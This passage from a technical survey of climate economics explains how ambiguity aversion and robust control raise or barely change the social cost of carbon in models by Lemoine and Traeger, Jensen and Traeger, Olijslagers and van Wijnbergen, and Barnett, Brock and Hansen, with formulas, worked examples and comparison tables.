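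Let h be the chance of crossing the threshold in the next year, V₀ the value of the future if that does not happen, and V₁ the lower value if it does. All three depend on emissions, and a prime marks the change caused by one more unit. For an ambiguity-neutral planner, the future cost of that unit is

−V₀′ + h(V₀′ − V₁′) + h′(V₀ − V₁)

The first term is the ordinary harm from emissions. The middle term, which Lemoine and Traeger call the differential welfare impact, arises because a unit emitted today may do more harm if the world tips than if it does not. The last term is the marginal hazard effect, which is the rise in the chance of tipping multiplied by the loss tipping would cause.

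Ambiguity aversion changes both effects, and in theory either can go up or down. It multiplies the marginal hazard effect by

[φ(V₀) − φ(V₁)] / [(V₀ − V₁) φ′(W)]

where W is the sure value that the planner would accept in place of the gamble between V₀ and V₁. Suppose tipping costs one unit of welfare and φ is exponential with γ = 1. The multiplier is then 1.7 when the chance of tipping is close to zero, falls to 1 when the chance reaches 42 percent, and is only 0.6 when tipping is nearly certain. Lemoine and Traeger give the intuition in terms of wealth: whatever the planner spends on reducing the danger is gone if the world tips anyway, and an ambiguity-averse planner cares most about having resources in that case. When the danger is small, this matters little and the planner pays more to reduce it.

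The differential welfare impact can raise or lower the carbon tax, but for a different reason. Ambiguity aversion puts more weight on the tipped world, where an extra ton of emissions does more harm, and less on the untipped world, where it still does some. In the climate model, the reduced weight on the untipped world often has the larger effect, so aversion often lowers the carbon tax through this channel.

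For their numerical work, Lemoine and Traeger added tipping points to DICE. The threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest temperature reached so far and 4.27 °C, so its expected value in 2005 was about 2.5 °C. Each time the world passes a temperature without tipping, the planner learns that the threshold is higher. After 0.73 °C of warming, a further 0.02 °C in one year has a 0.02/3.54, or about 0.6 percent, chance of causing tipping. When the chance is this low, ambiguity aversion raises the marginal hazard effect, and that effect outweighs the other channel.

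They considered two types of tipping point. One raises climate sensitivity from 3 °C to 4, 5 or 6 °C. The other makes oceans and forests remove 25, 50 or 75 percent less carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. For an ambiguity-neutral planner, the strongest versions increase the best carbon tax in 2015 from about $10 per ton of carbon dioxide to $13.50 and $14.

Ambiguity aversion adds much less to the carbon tax. Lemoine and Traeger raised the planner's aversion to uncertainty about the threshold from 2, the neutral value in their model, to 100. This raises the 2015 tax by 6 percent for the middle version of either tipping point. By 2050 the increase is 12 percent for the climate-sensitivity tipping point and 7 percent for the carbon-removal one. Peak warming changes by less than 0.2 °C.

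The planner in this model is well protected. If the climate tips toward higher sensitivity, the planner cuts emissions sharply, which limits the loss as long as the carbon dioxide stock is still fairly low. The planner also faces one tipping point at a time and knows in advance what effects it would have. A planner who was unsure of those effects as well as the threshold could well have a larger premium.

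### A planner who learns and responds

Jensen and Traeger removed the restriction to fixed paths for the case where climate sensitivity itself is uncertain. Their planner chooses emissions and investment every year, observes the temperature, and updates beliefs about climate sensitivity by Bayes' rule. Random weather makes each reading noisy, so the planner learns slowly. Learning is faster when there is more carbon in the atmosphere, but a planner who emits more in order to learn is worse off if sensitivity turns out to be high.

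The value of the future at time t satisfies

Vₜ = max { uₜ + β φ⁻¹( ∫ φ(E[Vₜ₊₁ | s]) dΠₜ(s) ) }

where uₜ is this year's utility, β is the discount factor, s is climate sensitivity and Πₜ is the planner's current belief about it. Each value of s acts as a candidate model. The planner averages over the weather in the ordinary way and applies φ only to uncertainty about s. These preferences are recursive: today's value depends on next year's, which already includes the best response to whatever the planner will have learned by then. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji developed this version in 2009 so that a planner would not make plans today and want to abandon them tomorrow for no new reason.

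Ambiguity aversion adds two multipliers to the social cost of carbon for each future year. Write W(s) for next year's expected value if climate sensitivity is s. The pessimism term is

P(s) = φ′(W(s)) / E[φ′(W)]

and it is greater than 1 when climate sensitivity is high and welfare therefore low. It equals the adjusted weight wₘ divided by the original weight qₘ, so it is the pessimistic reweighting of the previous section, repeated every year. The prudence term,

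R = E[φ′(W)] / φ′(φ⁻¹(E[φ(W)]))

is the factor K from the model of Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni, which scales the value of every future benefit. Jensen and Traeger, in *Pricing Climate Risk*, make the comparison with precautionary saving, where people put money aside against an uncertain future if their aversion to risk falls as they become richer. These yearly multipliers compound, so a prudence term of 1.001 every year would increase the value of a benefit a century away by about 10 percent.

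Jensen and Traeger state that their planner is always prudent, but Berger and colleagues showed that prudence fails with this kind of preferences when relative risk aversion is above 1, which makes utility negative. For example, if φ(x) = −(−x)² and x is equally likely to be −1 or −4, the prudence term is 0.86, which offsets part of the pessimism term.

The total effect is very small. Raising relative ambiguity aversion from 0 to 80 adds less than $4 to the social cost of carbon in 2015. In slides from August 2022, Jensen and Traeger estimate that aversion of up to 100 raises the 2020 price, roughly $80 per ton of carbon ($22 per ton of carbon dioxide), by between less than 1 percent and 8 percent. The increase is close to linear, so the value of 10 that Millner and colleagues consider representative adds about 1 percent. Ordinary uncertainty matters far more. Jensen and Traeger's earlier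 paper, *Optimally Climate Sensitive Policy under Uncertainty & Learning* (2013), found that uncertainty about climate sensitivity raises the present carbon tax by about 25 percent.

To see why aversion had so little effect, they compared an averse planner with a neutral one in many possible states of the world. In most states, the two planners value the future almost identically. The exceptions are states where climate sensitivity is high and very uncertain, the atmosphere holds a lot of carbon, and the capital stock is large. In states with a lot of carbon and very uncertain beliefs, an aversion of 80 raises the carbon price by almost 150 percent, but a planner who follows the best policy from the start does not expect to reach those states.

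Jensen and Traeger conclude that earlier studies found larger premiums because some held policy fixed and others used rules that amount to infinite ambiguity aversion. If climate sensitivity proves high and nobody responds, the case for a higher carbon price now is strong. But they question whether today's planner should tax carbon more heavily just because better-informed successors are expected to do nothing.

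The evidence for the first reason is indirect, because the 150 percent premium applies to a planner who starts in a bad position but responds optimally from then on. Jensen and Traeger do not isolate the effect of fixed policy, which would require recalculating the carbon price in the same model with policy held fixed.

The recursive formula is another reason the premium is small. When the planner applies φ, the candidate values of s differ only in what they imply for next year's temperature and for the beliefs the planner will hold after seeing it. Suppose one year of data reduces the variance of those beliefs by 5 percent. In a Bayesian model like this one, only 5 percent of the variance in the updated estimate then comes from the true value of s. The other 95 percent comes from the weather, to which the planner has no extra aversion. Slow learning therefore leads the planner to treat most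 of the news about the climate as ordinary risk, so an aversion of 80 is less extreme in this model than it sounds. Longer periods between decisions would make more of the news count as ambiguity, even with the same beliefs and the same φ.

Jensen and Traeger's choice of distribution for climate sensitivity may also keep the premium down. They use a normal distribution with a mean of 3 °C and a variance of 3, which needs only two variables to represent beliefs, instead of the 59 that Millner and colleagues faced. It gives about a 4 percent chance to a sensitivity above 6 °C, and the same chance to one below zero, which would mean that carbon dioxide cools the planet. Many published distributions have fatter upper tails, and Jensen and Traeger acknowledge that these could increase the premium. They also tried damages that rise with the cube of temperature, at lower levels of aversion. Such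 damages grow 8-fold when warming doubles, while damages in Weitzman's function grow about 15-fold between 2.5 and 5 °C. Jensen and Traeger therefore did not test the premium with damages as steep as those that produced the largest effects for Millner and colleagues.

### Climate disasters and the worst model

Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen (2024), in *Discounting the Future*, reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, warming causes disasters that destroy part of the world's consumption. In the main version, every degree of warming adds 4 percentage points to the yearly rate of disasters, and the average disaster destroys 1.6 percent of consumption. In a second version, disasters are half as frequent and twice as large. The planner does not know how frequent or large disasters really are.

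Their planner uses a worst-case rule. There is a best-estimate model and a set of alternatives that lie within a fixed distance of it, and the planner values the future as if the worst model in the set were true. A wider limit on the distance stands for more ambiguity, more aversion to it, or both. Emissions follow business as usual, with 3.87 °C of warming by 2100. The resulting social cost of carbon, in dollars per ton of carbon, is:

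| Planner's attitude | More frequent, smaller disasters | Less frequent, larger disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral to risk and ambiguity | $363 | $363 |
| Averse to risk only | $360 | $392 |
| Averse to risk and ambiguity | $599 | $664 |

Ambiguity aversion therefore raises the cost by 66 or 69 percent. Making emissions uncertain and tying them to economic output barely changes these percentages. Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen also attribute increases of up to 91 percent to ambiguity aversion, but that figure includes the effect of risk aversion.

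Their planner has Epstein–Zin preferences, which separate aversion to risk from willingness to shift consumption between periods. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution measures that willingness, and it is 1.5 in the table. At values above 1, fear of disasters makes the planner discount the future more heavily, which offsets part of the premium. At 1, this effect disappears, and the premium is 77 percent for the smaller disasters and 82 percent for the larger ones.

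### Which assumptions produce the difference

| Study | What is ambiguous | Later policy | Rule | Effect of ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millner and colleagues | Climate sensitivity | Fixed path | Smooth | Gain from the 560 path up by a fifth with standard damages, at an aversion of 50 |
| Lemoine and Traeger (2012) | Location of a tipping point | Adjusts every year | Smooth | 2015 carbon tax up 6%, at an aversion of 100 |
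| Jensen and Traeger | Climate sensitivity | Adjusts every year, with learning | Smooth | 2020 carbon price up by at most about 8%, at an aversion of 100 |
| Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen | Frequency and size of disasters | Business as usual, no learning | Worst case | Social cost of carbon up 66–69% |

Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen suggest that they found a much larger effect than Lemoine and Traeger did because their model uses more flexible preferences and its ambiguity concerns damages directly. The first reason is doubtful, since their formula still gives a premium of about 73 percent if we keep the same worst model but set both risk aversion and the elasticity to 1, which gives ordinary logarithmic utility.

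The business-as-usual path doesn't seem to be responsible for the premium either. In the main version, disasters in the worst model are 30 percent more frequent than in the best estimate and take 2.1 percent of consumption instead of 1.6. After an adjustment for risk aversion, they are 77 percent more costly. When the elasticity is 1, the harm from an extra ton is proportional to the cost of disasters, so the premium is also 77 percent. Emissions affect the dollar figure but cancel out of the percentage, so a planner on a stricter path would have the same percentage premium as long as the worst model stayed the same.

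So most of the increase in the carbon price comes from the worst-case rule. Suppose a planner with smooth preferences gave equal weights to two models in which disasters cost 0.23 and 1.77 times the best estimate. Moving the weight on the bad model from 50 to 55 percent would raise the carbon price by 8 percent, close to the top of Jensen and Traeger's range, while moving it to 100 percent, as the worst-case rule does, would raise the price by 77 percent. Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen note that their rule corresponds to infinite aversion in the smooth model, and that finite aversion would reduce the effect.

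The effect on the carbon price also depends on what the planner is unsure about. In the disaster model, the planner is unsure about the cost of disasters, which scales the harm from every ton emitted, so shifting to a worse model directly raises the carbon price. In the tipping-point model, the planner is unsure only about where the threshold lies. Learning would also change the effect, since the planner in the disaster model never rules out an alternative model, however much evidence accumulates.

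Infinite aversion is less extreme here than it sounds because it applies only to a narrow set of models. Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen chose the limit by asking how often someone with a century of data would confuse the worst model with the best estimate. This would happen 32 percent of the time for the smaller disasters and 25 percent for the larger ones, compared with 50 percent for pure guessing, so the worst model is hard to rule out. Jensen and Traeger could not apply infinite aversion to their own beliefs without first deciding which climate sensitivities to exclude, because a normal distribution has no highest value.

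The choice of limit largely determines how much ambiguity aversion adds to the carbon price. When Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen also made climate sensitivity ambiguous but kept the same limit, the social cost of carbon rose from $599 to $631. Raising the limit by half increased it to $697, nearly double the figure without ambiguity aversion.

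## Building a carbon price with robust control

Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen set a hard limit on how far the worst model could lie from their best estimate, and their carbon price depended heavily on that limit. Robust control can replace the limit with a penalty. The planner imagines an opponent who may distort the probabilities in any direction but faces a larger penalty the further they move. Engineers developed the method to steer systems that they could model only approximately. Hansen and Sargent bring it into statistical decision theory in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* to ask how prudent decisions should take deep uncertainty into account.

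### The opponent and the penalty

The planner starts from a baseline model, which gives outcome i the probability πᵢ. Once the planner has chosen an action a, the opponent replaces these probabilities with others, π*ᵢ, to make expected utility as low as possible. Relative entropy measures the size of the distortion:

D = Σ π*ᵢ log(π*ᵢ / πᵢ)

D is zero if the opponent changes nothing and positive otherwise. If the distorted probabilities were the true ones, D would be the average evidence against the baseline from each new observation. In *Navigating Uncertainty*, Hansen's reason for using such measures is that they are small for models that are hard to tell apart on historical evidence. The planner therefore worries most about errors that could have gone unnoticed.

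The planner's problem is

max over a, min over π*:  Σ π*ᵢ Uᵢ(a) + ξD

where Uᵢ(a) is the utility of outcome i and ξ is the penalty parameter. The opponent wants the total to be low, so the term ξD works against any distortion. A small ξ makes distortion cheap and the planner very cautious. As ξ grows without limit, the opponent stops distorting and the planner maximizes ordinary expected utility.

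For a given action, the opponent's best choice is

π*ᵢ = πᵢ exp(−Uᵢ/ξ) / Σ πⱼ exp(−Uⱼ/ξ)

This formula, the exponential tilt, multiplies each outcome's baseline probability by a factor that is larger when utility is lower. The denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1. Substituting the tilt back into the problem gives the planner's value for the action, −ξ log Σ πᵢ exp(−Uᵢ/ξ).

In an example with invented numbers, the baseline probability of severe warming is 10 percent. The planner loses 1 unit of utility if warming is severe and nothing otherwise. One more ton of carbon does $500 of harm if warming is severe and $20 if it is not, so the baseline carbon price is 0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 20 = $68.

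When ξ = 1, the factor for severe warming is exp(1) ≈ 2.72, which turns 0.1 into 0.272. The factor for the other outcome is 1, so its 0.9 stays the same. Dividing 0.272 by the total of 1.172 gives severe warming a probability of 23 percent, and the carbon price becomes $131.

| Penalty ξ | Probability of severe warming | Relative entropy | Carbon price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (baseline) | 10% | 0 | $68 |
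| 2 | 15% | 0.015 | $94 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.073 | $131 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.408 | $236 |
| 0.25 | 86% | 1.584 | $432 |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 2.303 | $500 |

On average, it would take about forty independent observations at ξ = 1, but only two at ξ = 0.25, for the evidence to favor the distorted probabilities by 20 to 1. We get only one observation of how severe warming turns out to be, so even large distortions could escape notice.

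### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

The example uses a single model. *Pricing Uncertainty Induced by Climate Change* (Barnett, Brock and Hansen, 2020) separates three layers of uncertainty: risk within a model, ambiguity across models, and misspecification, meaning that every model considered may have flaws nobody has identified.

Ellsberg's unknown urn can illustrate risk, ambiguity and misspecification. Given the number of red balls, the color of the next draw is a risk. The number of red balls is ambiguous. But all 101 candidate models, one for each possible number of red balls, assume that each ball is equally likely to be drawn. If the red balls are slightly heavier and settle at the bottom, all 101 are misspecified. In climate economics, random weather is a risk, the choice among climate models is ambiguous, and a feedback missing from all of them is a misspecification.

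The opponent distorts something different for each kind of doubt. Under ambiguity, it changes the model weights but not the models themselves. The tilt then applies to each model's expected utility, so the adjusted weight on model m is proportional to qₘ exp(−EUₘ/ξ). This is the formula for pessimistic reweighting in the smooth ambiguity model with an exponential φ and γ = 1/ξ, so the direction test applies unchanged.

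Under misspecification, the opponent changes the probabilities inside a model. A planner who worries about this makes the same choices as one who trusts the model but is more averse to risk. Barnett and colleagues (2026) use logarithmic utility and penalties of 0.1 and 0.05, which correspond to relative risk aversion of 11 and 21 if we ignore the reweighting of climate models. Both are far above the value of 2 that Millner and colleagues used with DICE. In slides from August 2025, Hansen remarks that this equivalent risk aversion is hard to interpret for climate policy. It doesn't show which part of the model the planner distrusts, whereas the distorted probabilities do.

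Robust control lets a planner guard against a model that gives familiar outcomes the wrong probabilities, but not against one that omits an outcome nobody thought of. Relative entropy is infinite if the distorted model gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability in the baseline, so the opponent never chooses such a distortion, however small ξ is.

### Shocks, climate models and sudden events

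The 2026 climate model runs in continuous time, and the opponent can distort the probabilities at every moment. Let V be the value the planner assigns to the whole future, given the current state of the economy and climate.

Ordinary random shocks, such as good and bad years for the economy, average zero in the baseline. The opponent shifts their average to

H = −σV′/ξ

measured in standard deviations. Here σ is the size of the shock and V′ is the change in V when the affected quantity rises by one unit. The shift is larger where shocks matter more to the planner, and always in the harmful direction. Its cost to the opponent is ½ξH², because the relative entropy between two normal distributions with the same spread is half the squared distance between their averages. If V′ is 1, σ is 0.02 and ξ is 0.1, H is −0.2. The planner then acts as if the quantity grew 0.4 percentage points a year more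 slowly than the baseline predicts.

The climate models differ in θ, the warming caused by a given amount of emissions. Barnett and colleagues start with equal weights on 144 of them, and the opponent changes the weight on model m to

wₘ = exp(cEθₘ/ξₐ) / Σ exp(cEθₙ/ξₐ)

where E is current emissions, c is the loss in V from one more degree of warming, and ξₐ is a separate penalty for distorting model weights. The weights tilt toward the models with the strongest warming, and more steeply when emissions are high or another degree would do a lot of harm.

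A sudden event has a yearly rate rather than an average. The opponent multiplies that rate by

M = exp(−(V_after − V)/ξ)

where V_after is the planner's value once the event has happened. If the event would cost 0.1 units of value and ξ is 0.1, M is 2.72, so a rate of 1 percent a year becomes 2.7 percent. If the event would bring a gain of 0.1 units, the rate falls to 0.37 percent. A pessimistic planner therefore expects disasters sooner and good news later, including the clean-technology breakthrough that this model also contains.

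Damage is the main source of bad news in the model. At some point between 1.5 and 2.5 °C of warming, an event reveals how steeply damage will rise from then on. The twenty possible curves are equally likely in the baseline. The opponent treats each curve as an event with its own rate and applies the largest multipliers to those with the greatest losses. The curves differ in one number, called "damage curvature" below, which ranges from 0 to 0.33.

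| Average under the planner's probabilities | Baseline | ξ = 0.1 | ξ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming per trillion tons of carbon | 1.86 °C | 1.89 °C | 1.95 °C |
| Damage curvature | 0.167 | 0.211 | 0.274 |
| Extra loss of consumption one degree past the event, at that curvature | 8% | 10% | 13% |

The last row follows from the damage formula, in which curvature k multiplies consumption by exp(−k/2) one degree past the event.

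Even with the stronger aversion, the warming response rises by only 5 percent, while damage curvature rises by 64 percent. One reason is that the 144 climate models mostly agree. The opponent greatly changes the weights on models with responses near 1 or 2.5 °C, but there are few of them, so the average hardly moves. The twenty damage curves are spread evenly from harmless to very severe, so shifting weight toward the severe ones can raise the average much more.

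The two penalties, ξ and ξₐ, can be set separately. For each value of ξ, Barnett and colleagues set ξₐ so that the model weights initially shift expected warming by as much as a distortion of the temperature shocks would. A lower ξₐ would raise the average response further. Their comparison therefore shows which doubts matter more under these settings, and it might not hold for a planner who especially distrusted climate models.

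### From distorted probabilities to a carbon price

To get a carbon price, the planner adds up the discounted harm from one more ton of emissions under the distorted probabilities. Barnett and colleagues did this in 2020 using only the ambiguity layer. They switched off misspecification by making its penalty infinite, and they left out learning because the range of estimates for climate sensitivity had hardly narrowed in thirty years.

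The planner has logarithmic utility, discounts it at 1 percent a year, and can spend output on finding new fossil fuel reserves. Warming is proportional to cumulative emissions. Estimates of the response average 1.7 °C per trillion tons of carbon, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.9 to 2.5 °C. The model gives equal weight to two damage functions. One gives a loss of about 2 percent at 3 °C, and the other starts out the same but becomes much steeper at higher temperatures.

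Pessimistic reweighting accounts for roughly half of the resulting carbon price, and its share grows over the century, even though the weights on the damage functions change little. The steeper function's weight stays at 50 percent for the first fifty years, while the two functions still give the same damages at the temperatures reached, and rises to only 58 percent after a century.

Strong warming is much more harmful if damage is steep, so the opponent gains most by making the two occur together. Barnett and colleagues find that the distribution of the warming response shifts much further under the steep damage function than under the mild one. As a result, the planner with equal weights chooses nearly the same emissions, and gets nearly the same carbon price, as one who is certain that damage is steep.

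Uncertainty about warming and uncertainty about damages amplify each other, as a small calculation shows. Let the loss be the product of a warming factor and a damage factor, each equally likely to be 1 or 2, and set ξ = 2. The baseline expected loss is 2.25. If only one factor is uncertain and the other is fixed at 1.5, the opponent raises the expected loss to 2.52. If both are uncertain, the expected loss rises to 2.91, which is more than the two separate increases combined would produce. Jensen and Traeger's study leaves out this interaction because it makes only climate sensitivity ambiguous.

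Barnett and colleagues also tried a version in which warming slows economic growth instead of reducing the level of consumption. Prices are in 2010 dollars per ton of carbon, and emissions are in billions of tons of carbon a year.

| | Initial emissions | Initial price | Price after 50 years | Price after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity-neutral planner | 2.4 | $240 | $708 | $1,996 |
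| Ambiguity-averse planner | 1.4 | $411 | $1,168 | $3,244 |
| Part of the averse planner's price due to reweighting | – | $209 | $590 | $1,638 |

We can report the initial ambiguity premium in three ways. Reweighting the probabilities accounts for $209 of the averse planner's $411 carbon price, or 51 percent. The averse planner's price is also 71 percent higher than the neutral planner's. With the averse planner's emissions and the baseline probabilities, the price is $202, so reweighting adds 103 percent.

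The 71 percent and 103 percent figures differ because the averse planner emits less, which makes each remaining ton less harmful. Jensen and Traeger compare two planners, each following their own best policy, so their premium of at most about 8 percent is comparable with the 71 percent. Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen hold emissions fixed, so their 66 to 69 percent is more comparable with the 103 percent.

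The dollar amounts in the growth version deserve little confidence. They depend on statistical estimates of how temperature affects growth across countries, and Barnett and colleagues warn that evidence from poor tropical countries may overstate the effect elsewhere. An error in those estimates would change both planners' prices. The percentages depend more on the penalty parameter.

### How to judge the penalty parameter

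The value of ξ can't be interpreted by itself because it depends on the units of utility. If we doubled every utility, we would have to double ξ to get the same policy. Barnett and colleagues used 1/4000 when warming reduced consumption and 1/175 when it reduced growth. They chose the second value to keep relative entropy after a century about the same, at 0.19 compared with 0.20. A planner who used 1/4000 in the growth version would have been far more averse to ambiguity.

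People can judge the probabilities that ξ produces. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1952 that anyone using a worst-case rule should look at the worst case and ask whether it is reasonable. To apply his advice, the planner picks a value of ξ, solves the model, and reads off the distorted probabilities. If no sensible person could believe them, ξ is too small. Under fairly general conditions, the robust policy is also the best policy for someone who simply believes those probabilities.

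The climate distortions in Barnett and colleagues' 2020 paper look mild. With the low-damage function alone, the average warming response rises from 1.73 to 1.80 °C at the start and to 1.93 °C after a century. The baseline standard deviation is 0.49 °C, so even the later figure is well within the range of ordinary scientific disagreement. Barnett and colleagues stress that the distorted values are a device for finding a cautious policy, not the planner's beliefs. A planner may use 1.93 °C in the calculation while still regarding 1.73 °C as the best estimate.

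Barnett and colleagues (2026) do not recommend a particular ξ. They argue that researchers should not impose a degree of aversion on society, and they report results for several values instead. That seems like the right division of labor, but someone still has to choose a value, because a government that wants one carbon price can't set a range.

A more formal check is the detection test that Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen applied to their worst-case model. It measures how often someone with a century of data would confuse the distorted model with the baseline. In the earlier shock example, where H = −0.2, the error rate is 16 percent. Raising ξ from 0.1 to 0.2 would change H to −0.1 and raise the error rate to 31 percent, closer to the 50 percent expected from pure guessing.

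This check works well for shocks that arrive every year and badly for rare disasters. If an event has a baseline rate of 0.1 percent a year and the opponent raises it to 0.27 percent, someone with a century of data would still misidentify the rate 43 percent of the time. Even a tenfold increase, to 1 percent, leaves an error rate of 23 percent, close to the 25 percent that Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen accepted for their larger disasters. The historical record therefore barely restricts how pessimistic a planner may be about a catastrophe that has never happened.

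The damage curves of 2026 are an extreme case, because nothing the planner observes before the damage event distinguishes one curve from another. Even with unlimited earlier data, the planner couldn't distinguish an average curvature of 0.167 from one of 0.274. Whether 0.274 is too pessimistic is purely a matter of judgment, and it depends on how seriously we take the equal baseline weights on the twenty curves, which were themselves a modeling choice.

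Sometimes ξ has a mathematical lower limit. Suppose the warming response θ has a normal distribution with variance v, and the loss is kθ². The tilt multiplies the probability of each θ by exp(kθ²/ξ). If ξ is below 2kv, this factor grows faster than the normal distribution's tail shrinks, so the expected loss becomes infinite and the model can no longer rank policies. Control engineers call this limit a breakdown point. It depends on the shape the modeler assumed for the far tail, where nobody has data.

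### Does robust control assume unlimited aversion?

Jensen and Traeger object that robust control corresponds to infinite ambiguity aversion in the smooth model. They cite a 2001 paper by Hansen and Sargent, in which robust control is equivalent, under certain assumptions, to judging each policy by its worst expected outcome. If the objection holds, the large premiums in these studies reflect a preference that few people would defend.

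*Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) shows that penalized reweighting of the models is a special case of the smooth ambiguity model, with an exponential φ. The planner's ambiguity aversion is then 1/ξ, where ξ is the penalty parameter, so it is finite for any positive ξ. The planner ignores all but the worst model only in the limit as ξ approaches zero.

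Jensen and Traeger have a point about the version with a hard limit, where the planner judges each policy by the worst probabilities within the limit. In any single problem, the penalty and the limit can lead to the same choice. In the carbon price example, a penalty of ξ = 1 produced a relative entropy of 0.073 and a 23 percent probability of severe warming. A planner with no penalty but a limit of 0.073 would also get 23 percent, and would appear infinitely averse over a narrow set of probabilities.

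The limit and the penalty give different probabilities when the stakes change. Suppose adaptation halves the loss from severe warming, from 1 unit to 0.5. The planner with the limit still uses 23 percent, because the opponent has the same room to distort and still gains by using all of it. With the penalty, the opponent now gains less from distorting, so the probability falls to 15 percent. Policies that reduce the danger therefore also reduce pessimism under a penalty, as they do in the smooth model. They don't reduce it under a limit, which is why the percentage premium in the disaster model of Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen did not depend on the emissions path.

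Jensen and Traeger add that, as far as they know, robust control has no recursive interpretation. Hansen and Miao supply one that builds today's value from the adjusted value a moment later and lets the planner update beliefs along the way. The objection still partly applies to the climate results, though, because Barnett and colleagues let their planner adjust emissions over time but keep the baseline weights on the climate models fixed. Their prices therefore leave out the slow learning about climate sensitivity that Jensen and Traeger's planner goes through.

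A subtler disagreement concerns the length of a period. Suppose two equally weighted models differ by 0.02 units of utility for each year that passes, and ξ is 0.1. Ignoring anything the planner learns about later years, the weight on the worse model depends on how often the planner applies the tilt:

| Length of a period | Difference between the models | Weight on the worse model |
|---|---|---|
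| One month | 0.0017 | 50.4% |
| One year | 0.02 | 55% |
| Ten years | 0.2 | 88% |

If ξ stays fixed as the periods get shorter, the models differ less and less within each period, and ambiguity aversion disappears in the limit. Hansen and Miao avoid this by making the penalty ξ proportional to the length of the period. In the example, a planner with monthly periods would use ξ = 0.1/12 and again give the worse model a weight of 55 percent.

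Aversion per period, 1/ξ, then grows without limit as the periods shrink. Hansen and Miao think it is misguided to read this as the infinite aversion that Jensen and Traeger complain of, and they draw an analogy with discounting. A planner who discounts by 2 percent a year hardly discounts from one second to the next, but nobody concludes that the planner is infinitely patient.

The comparison is persuasive, and it also helps explain the low premium in Jensen and Traeger's simulations, where the planner applies a fixed aversion once a year. Urn experiments measure how people feel about a single bet, so they can't settle which period length is right. Hansen and Miao concede that there is no perfect way to convert an aversion parameter from one period length to another, so a figure such as 10 or 80 means little until we know how often the planner applies it.

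## Adding a one-time breakthrough and the option to wait

In the climate models so far, the planner chooses how much carbon to emit and can adjust the amount a little every year. A launch is a single event that changes everything after it. Economists have studied two problems closer to this. In one, research spending hastens a sudden discovery that ends carbon emissions. In the other, a decision-maker chooses when to take an irreversible step.

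### A discovery that ends emissions

The 2026 model of Barnett and colleagues contains such a discovery. The planner divides output among consumption, ordinary investment and research into clean energy. Research adds to a stock of knowledge, R, and the yearly chance of a discovery is proportional to that stock:

yearly chance of discovery = 0.0009 × R

The stock of knowledge, R, starts at 13.1, so the chance of a breakthrough in the first year is about 1.2 percent. Apart from random shocks, R grows by 0.1 × √(I × R) a year, where I is research spending, so quadrupling spending only doubles the knowledge added. If the chance stayed at its starting level, the median wait for a breakthrough would be 59 years. In a simplified version with no aversion to uncertainty, research shortens the median wait to about 33 years.

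Eliminating emissions would cost half of output before the discovery, far more than the 11 percent that DICE assumes for 2020. Once the discovery arrives, clean energy costs nothing extra, so emissions, warming and the research all stop. If the planner hasn't yet learned how steeply damage would rise, it no longer makes a difference, and the only uncertainty that still matters is the economy's ordinary ups and downs.

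Aversion to uncertainty affects the planner's interest in research in two opposing ways. Aversion here covers both misspecification and ambiguity, and a smaller ξ means more of it. First, it makes success look more distant. Under the distorted probabilities, the median time to discovery rises from 33 years to 43 at ξ = 0.1 and 66 at ξ = 0.05. The planner at ξ = 0.05 spends nearly four times as much on research as a neutral planner, yet plans as if the discovery will take twice as long.

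Second, greater aversion makes success look more valuable. Before the discovery, the planner has to worry about the climate, the damage and the research itself, so greater aversion sharply lowers the value of the planner's situation. After the discovery, most of those worries are gone and greater aversion lowers the value much less, so the gap between the two situations widens.

### How research and emissions respond

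In the full model, the second effect is stronger at both levels of aversion. Barnett and colleagues also solved the model with the planner doubting only one part of it at a time. Below, initial research spending is given as a share of output, and initial emissions are in billions of tons of carbon a year.

| What the planner doubts | Research, ξ = 0.1 | Research, ξ = 0.05 | Emissions, ξ = 0.1 | Emissions, ξ = 0.05 |
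|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (neutral) | 0.63% | 0.63% | 9.32 | 9.32 |
| Response of the climate | 0.63% | 0.64% | 9.31 | 9.31 |
| Damage from warming | 0.67% | 0.71% | 9.29 | 9.27 |
| Productivity of the economy | 0.61% | 0.58% | 9.32 | 9.33 |
| Research and discovery | 1.23% | 2.23% | 9.09 | 8.79 |
| Everything | 1.44% | 3.34% | 9.01 | 8.48 |

Doubts about the discovery matter far more than doubts about the climate or the damage, even for emissions. A planner who fears that the move away from carbon is far off expects more years of warming, which makes each ton emitted today more harmful. The doubts also reinforce one another. At ξ = 0.05, they raise research by 2.71 percentage points together, compared with 1.64 points when their separate effects are added up.

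Ambiguity aversion raises the social cost of warming more than the value of knowledge, by 3.4-fold against 2.3-fold between the neutral planner and the one with ξ = 0.05. Research spending still grows much more than abatement because of the cost curves that Barnett and colleagues assumed. Their formula for knowledge makes the best level of research spending proportional to the square of knowledge's value, so the 2.3-fold rise in value accounts for the whole 5.3-fold increase in spending, from 0.63 to 3.34 percent. The marginal cost of abatement rises with the square of the fraction of emissions cut, so a carbon price about four times as high only doubles the cut. With no abatement, the economy would emit about 10.2 billion tons at the start. The neutral planner cuts 9 percent of that, and the most averse one cuts 17 percent.

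The size of the research response also depends on how badly the planner needs the discovery. If eliminating emissions without it would cost 10 percent of output (close to the figure in DICE) instead of half, research rises from 0.31 percent of output to 0.45 and 0.64, so it doubles instead of growing fivefold. Barnett and colleagues also tried a version in which a first discovery halves the cost of clean energy and a second eliminates it. Research still rises in that version, from 1.2 percent of output to 2.0 and 3.5.

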